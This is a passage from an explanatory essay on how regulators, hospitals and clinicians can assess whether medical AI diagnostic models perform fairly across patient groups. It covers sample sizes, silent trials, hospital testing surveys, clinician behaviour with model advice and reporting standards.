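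However, an adequate sample can be very expensive. An equivalence test with a five-point margin needs 870 ill patients from the group being assessed. If that group makes up 10% of ill patients, the developer would have to find 8,700 ill patients, and if 5% of the people tested are ill, it would have to test 174,000 people. Searching only for ill patients from the group would reduce the number, but for a rare disease there may not be 870 of them in the country. A large company could afford such a study more easily than a small one, so a strict rule could also reduce competition.

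Delaying a model because it fails a fairness rule can harm the patients the rule is meant to protect. Suppose doctors working alone catch 70% of cases in both women and men, and doctors using a model catch 78% in women and 85% in men. The model would fail a rule that allows at most a five-point gap between the groups, but without it doctors would miss 80 more cases per 1,000 ill women and 150 more per 1,000 ill men. If doctors using the model caught only 65% of cases in women, though, the model would leave women worse off.

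A regulator can distinguish these two situations only by comparing each group's results with and without the model. In its draft guidance, the FDA already describes studies where clinicians read images with and without a device's help as the usual main test for imaging aids. But it doesn't ask for enough patients to make the comparison within each group.

A regulator could set the required sample size according to how much harm an error would do, and allow limited use where a group is too small to test. It could also require developers that compare groups to publish the number of ill patients tested in each group and the confidence interval for each difference between groups. This would need no new patients and would not delay any product, because developers already know the numbers and can calculate the intervals in minutes. Hospitals could then see whether "no significant difference" came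 from 2,000 ill patients or from 15.

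## How hospitals and clinicians can judge a model before using it

Even if a developer publishes every confidence interval, it can't tell a hospital how the model will perform there. Only the hospital can test the model on its own patients, at the threshold it plans to use, with the staff who will respond to a flag. For instance, a hospital with a single CT scanner might have to raise the pneumonia model's threshold so that it flags fewer patients, which could change the gap between women and men.

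*Preparing for the bedside* describes how one health system checked a model that predicts postpartum depression. The model was biased on data from the academic hospital where it was developed, but less biased on data from a wider network of academic hospitals. Relying on the network's results would have led to underestimating the problem at the original hospital. The researchers then compared five ways of reducing the bias at each of three thresholds, and chose using both expert opinion and numerical results. A hospital that chooses among so many combinations should check its choice on later patients.

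### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients but hides the results from everyone who treats them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that this stage has received less attention than building models or testing them in formal clinical studies. A trial that compares patient groups could go like this:

1. The hospital connects the model to its live records and fixes the threshold, the groups and the tolerance margin.
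2. The model scores patients as their data arrive, and the scores go to a file that the treating staff can't open.
3. Clinicians who haven't seen the scores establish who had the disease. They also follow up a random sample of patients who never had the confirming test.
4. The hospital compares the model's errors between groups, and compares the model with the care that each group already gets.

Live data can differ a lot from the records used to build a model. A blood result may be recorded under the time the sample was taken but reach the system hours later, so a model tested on old records can use results that would not yet have been available in live use. *The silent trial* reports a model with an AUROC of 0.90 on past data but 0.50 on live data, no better than chance. After the researchers revised it, the model reached 0.85 on data from the same trial and 0.91 in a second silent trial.

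Hiding the scores also keeps them from affecting the outcomes used to judge the model. If staff can see alerts, a doctor may treat a flagged patient in time to prevent an emergency, and the correct alert will then look like a false alarm in the records.

In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared patient groups in a silent trial of their model, which predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. The model scored patients every 30 minutes for 90 days, and 62 of the 1,005 patients had a total of 99 emergencies. It gave an alert between one and 24 hours before 73% of the emergencies, compared with 39% for the hospital's existing warning tool and 23% for the staff's twice-daily meetings about high-risk patients.

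| Patients | Emergencies detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 83% | 72% to 93% |
| Black | 57% | 33% to 81% |
| Other races | 69% | 50% to 85% |
| Private insurance | 76% | 63% to 87% |
| Medicaid | 71% | 58% to 83% |

Tweedy and colleagues write that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups" because none of the differences was statistically significant. That conclusion is wrong for race, where the gap between white and Black patients was 26 points (P = 0.07). The published intervals imply that the 90% interval for this gap is very roughly 4 to 48 points. An equivalence test with a five-point margin would be inconclusive and close to a fail.

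Only 15 Black patients and 29 white patients had an emergency. Counting each patient once, a comparison of that size would usually detect only gaps of at least about 40 points. Some patients had several emergencies, which the significance test treated as independent, so the uncertainty may be larger than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that their fairness tests had little statistical power and call for a longer trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 26 points, they would need about 37 Black patients with an emergency, which would take about seven months at the same rate.

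Waiting that long could also harm patients. The model gave advance warning of eight of the ten cardiac arrests in the trial, but the treating staff saw none of those alerts. Nobody knows whether the alerts would have prevented any arrests, and staff had already identified five of the ten patients as high-risk in their meetings. If the model detects more emergencies in Black patients than the existing methods do, the hospital could reasonably turn the alerts on while it keeps measuring the gap.

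### How many hospitals test their models

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 65% of 2,425 US hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models. According to the University of Minnesota, 61% of the hospitals that used them had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) added results from 2024 in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. The table shows what share of hospitals with predictive models had tested all or most of those models locally.

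| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Part of a hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |

Nearly all the progress in testing for bias came from hospitals that belong to a system. In 2024, independent hospitals were half as likely as system hospitals to test for bias, and much less likely to use predictive models (37% against 86%). Money and expertise probably explain much of this. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in the 2023 data, hospitals with higher profit margins and hospitals that built their own models tested more often.

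In 2024, another 21% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for bias. About three quarters said several people or committees were accountable for testing models, which may be part of the reason.

These surveys probably overstate how much useful testing hospitals do. The question gave equal false positive rates across races as an example of a bias test but didn't cover how many patients were included, so a hospital could answer yes after a comparison based on 15 Black patients. The surveys also cover models that predict missed appointments or simplify billing, and MedTech Dive notes that the 2023 study didn't show how many of the models were medical devices. Only about half of the hospitals answered the 2024 survey.

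*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that in 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, 77% used generative AI and 55% used AI to help interpret medical images. The study doesn't report how many hospitals tested these tools.

### When doctors use a fair model

A hospital could test its model perfectly and still give unequal care, because doctors decide how to use its suggestions. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) studied these decisions in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, an online experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries. The experiment used 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases. For each photograph, a doctor gave up to three diagnoses, then saw the model's suggestion and chose whether to add it, make it the leading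 diagnosis or ignore it.

Without the model, the dermatologists included the right diagnosis for 38% of photographs and the primary care doctors for 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin than on light skin. The model was right 47% of the time and was similarly accurate on every skin tone, so it would have passed a fairness assessment based on accuracy.

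On the eight main diseases, the model's suggestions raised the share of correct leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary care doctors. But the gap in primary care doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin widened by five percentage points. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists. The researchers suggest that the model prompted doctors to consider diagnoses they hadn't thought of, and that primary care doctors knew less about which ones they could rule out on dark skin.

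The primary care doctors' accuracy rose by nine points on average while the gap between light and dark skin widened by five, so patients with dark skin also benefited, but less. Without the model, the gap would have been smaller and the doctors less accurate for everyone. A hospital might do better to use the model and refer uncertain cases in patients with dark skin to a dermatologist.

The layout of the screen mattered more than skin tone. When the researchers moved the button for replacing the leading diagnosis from the top of the list to the bottom, the accuracy of leading diagnoses was 12 points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary care doctors. A hospital therefore needs to test the model with the software its staff will use. Hospitals can't use the experiment to predict the size of any gap in a clinic, where doctors can examine patients and ask them questions.

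Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied a deliberately biased model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation of the model's predictions.

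Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarizes results in which doctors' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary model and its explanations, but fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased model. Explanations did not prevent the harm. If a model were ordinary for one patient group and biased in this way for another, doctors who had been equally accurate for both could become about 16 points less accurate for the second group than for the first. Having a doctor make the final decision is therefore a poor safeguard against a biased model.

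In a smaller experiment, AI advice did not widen the gap in doctors' scores between patients. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The doctors answered four questions, received advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Scores rose by about 18 points for both patients, from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman.

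This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case with 25 doctors per patient, too few to rule out a moderate difference in the effect of the advice. A researcher also watched the doctors by video call, which may have made them more careful than usual. Groh and colleagues studied far more doctors and cases, so their result deserves more weight.

None of these experiments used a current model. A more accurate model would help more patients, but doctors may also follow it more readily when it is wrong. Groh and colleagues gave some doctors an artificially improved model that was right 84% of the time. On photographs where it and the ordinary model made the same suggestion, dermatologists changed their diagnoses 47% of the time with the improved model and 40% with the ordinary one.

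### From a flag to treatment

Doctors trust a model selectively, which is sensible if they trust it less where it is less accurate, but harmful if their trust depends on who the patient is rather than how well the model works for that patient. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) argues that differences in a model's reliability between groups should affect when the model hands a case to a clinician.

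In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with the model's wrong suggestion less than 2% of the time. When all of their own diagnoses were wrong, they adopted the wrong suggestion as their leading diagnosis 10% to 14% of the time. Doctors may therefore have the most trouble catching a model's errors in the patients they know least about.

Staff may also learn to ignore alerts. In the Philadelphia trial, only 4% of alerts were followed by an emergency within a day. The pneumonia model's flags are wrong more often for women than for men, and a doctor who notices this could start taking flags for women less seriously.

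Even if doctors respond to every flag, patients may not get the same follow-up. Groh and colleagues asked doctors whether they would order a biopsy for the patient in each photograph. For a rare and potentially fatal skin lymphoma, both dermatologists and primary care doctors chose a biopsy significantly less often when the patient had dark skin. For eczema and another common, harmless rash, dermatologists chose biopsies more often for patients with dark skin. Patients may also miss a scan because they can't afford it or can't get time off work.

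Small differences at each stage add up. Suppose 100 women and 100 men are ill, and doctors would have missed all of them without the model.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 85 | 85 |
| Doctor orders a scan (90% and 80% of those flagged) | 76.5 | 68 |
| Patient gets the scan (95% and 80% of those ordered) | 73 | 54 |

The care that patients receive differs by 18 points between groups, even though the model is equally sensitive for both. A silent trial can't reveal this gap because nobody acts on the flags. The hospital has to introduce the model on a small scale and record what happens after each flag.

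Checking whether doctors act on the model's flags equally often in each group takes fewer patients than testing the model's sensitivity, because every flagged patient counts, ill or not. About 200 flagged patients per group are enough to detect a difference between 90% and 80% in how often doctors order a scan. The hospital should compare patients with similar scores, since doctors may have good reason to act more often on high scores.

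### What reporting standards let a reader check

Most clinicians will have to judge a model from a published study. Three sets of guidelines cover what such a study should contain:

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. It asks for performance with confidence intervals, including for important patient groups, and for a description of anything the developers did to make the model fairer.
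- STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. According to Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, it addresses the datasets, the evaluation, bias and how far the results apply elsewhere.
- STANDING Together covers the datasets themselves. It asks the people who publish a dataset to describe who is in it, which groups are missing and what its limitations are.

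A study can follow these guidelines and still use a weak test or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Tweedy and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and called their model fair despite the 26-point gap. Readers can see the problem only because they reported the sensitivity and interval for each group.

### Nine questions about a fairness claim

A clinician can ask a sales representative these questions or look for the answers in a paper. The sample answers are for the pneumonia model.

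| Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which error did you compare, and at what threshold? | "Missed pneumonia, at the threshold you will use." | "AUROC was similar in women and men." |
| How many ill patients were in the smallest group? | "900 women. The 90% interval for the gap was −2 to 4 points." | "We tested 20,000 patients and found no significant difference." |
| Did you set the margin and the measure in advance? | "Yes. Here is the dated plan, with the reason for five points." | "It passed most of the fairness metrics we tried." |
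| How do you know the diagnoses were right in every group? | "Radiologists rechecked a random sample from each group, including patients the model had cleared." | "We used the diagnoses in the records." |
| Whom did you leave out? | "6% had no recorded race. The result holds whichever group they belong to." | "We removed incomplete records." |
| Did the groups differ in age or severity? | "Yes. Here is the gap before and after adjusting for each." | "The gap disappeared after adjustment." |
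| Where did you test it? | "At six hospitals that had no part in development. Here are the results for each, including two like yours." | "On a large, diverse, multicenter dataset." |
| Is this the version we would get? | "Yes, with the same settings. We retest after every update and send you the results." | "The new version is even better." |
| What did doctors do with the flags? | "They ordered scans for 91% of flagged women and 92% of flagged men with similar scores." | "A doctor always makes the final decision." |

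If an answer is inadequate, the hospital has to find the answer itself or limit how it uses the model, though the inadequate answer doesn't show that the model is unfair. The most urgent question depends on the product. For a language model that the developer updates every month, it is which version was tested. For a model that diagnoses a rare disease, it is how many ill patients the assessment included.

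### Who should do the testing

Doctors' organizations tend to make developers responsible for testing and errors. The American Medical Association's AI policy is that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems are best placed to manage liability for the systems' errors and must accept it. In an association survey reported by HIT Consultant (2026), 88% of respondents said robust safety validation was important for wider adoption. The American College of Radiology has asked for mandatory testing across diverse populations, and developers would do most of that work too.

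There is a good case for making the developer, rather than hospitals, responsible for checking that a model is fair. The developer can examine the training data and repair the model, which a doctor usually cannot do. One large study by the developer is also cheaper than hundreds of small ones by its customers, and it can include enough patients from small groups. If hospitals carry the liability, developers have less reason to look for problems.

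Others argue that only the hospital can find out whether a model works there. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for local evaluation and introduce an international project on testing medical AI where it will be used. McCradden, who leads the project, wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. The postpartum depression model supports the case for local evaluation, since its bias differed between datasets. So does the experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which one model's effect depended on which doctors used it.

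A strict requirement for local trials could keep the hospitals with the fewest resources from using AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, concludes that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained staff to oversee AI adequately. Even with expert staff, a critical access hospital, which has fewer than 25 beds, might need decades to see enough ill patients from a minority group for a local trial.

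In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, began certifying hospitals for responsible use of AI. HIT Consultant reports that the certification standards include reducing bias and monitoring performance. Certification is voluntary, so hospitals that already test their models are probably the most likely to apply.

I think the developer and the hospital should each be responsible for what only they can measure. The developer should show that the model's error rates are acceptable at several outside hospitals, using enough ill patients from each group. The hospital should check that the model works on its live data and that staff respond to flags equally across patient groups. Small hospitals could run silent trials together and share the results. A purchase contract could require the developer to pay for the trial and report every update.

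This division leaves out patients from groups too small for either side to test. If the model misses a disease in one of these patients, the developer can point to the hospital's decision to use the model, and the hospital can point to the developer's approval. The contract should therefore name those groups and state who will review their cases.
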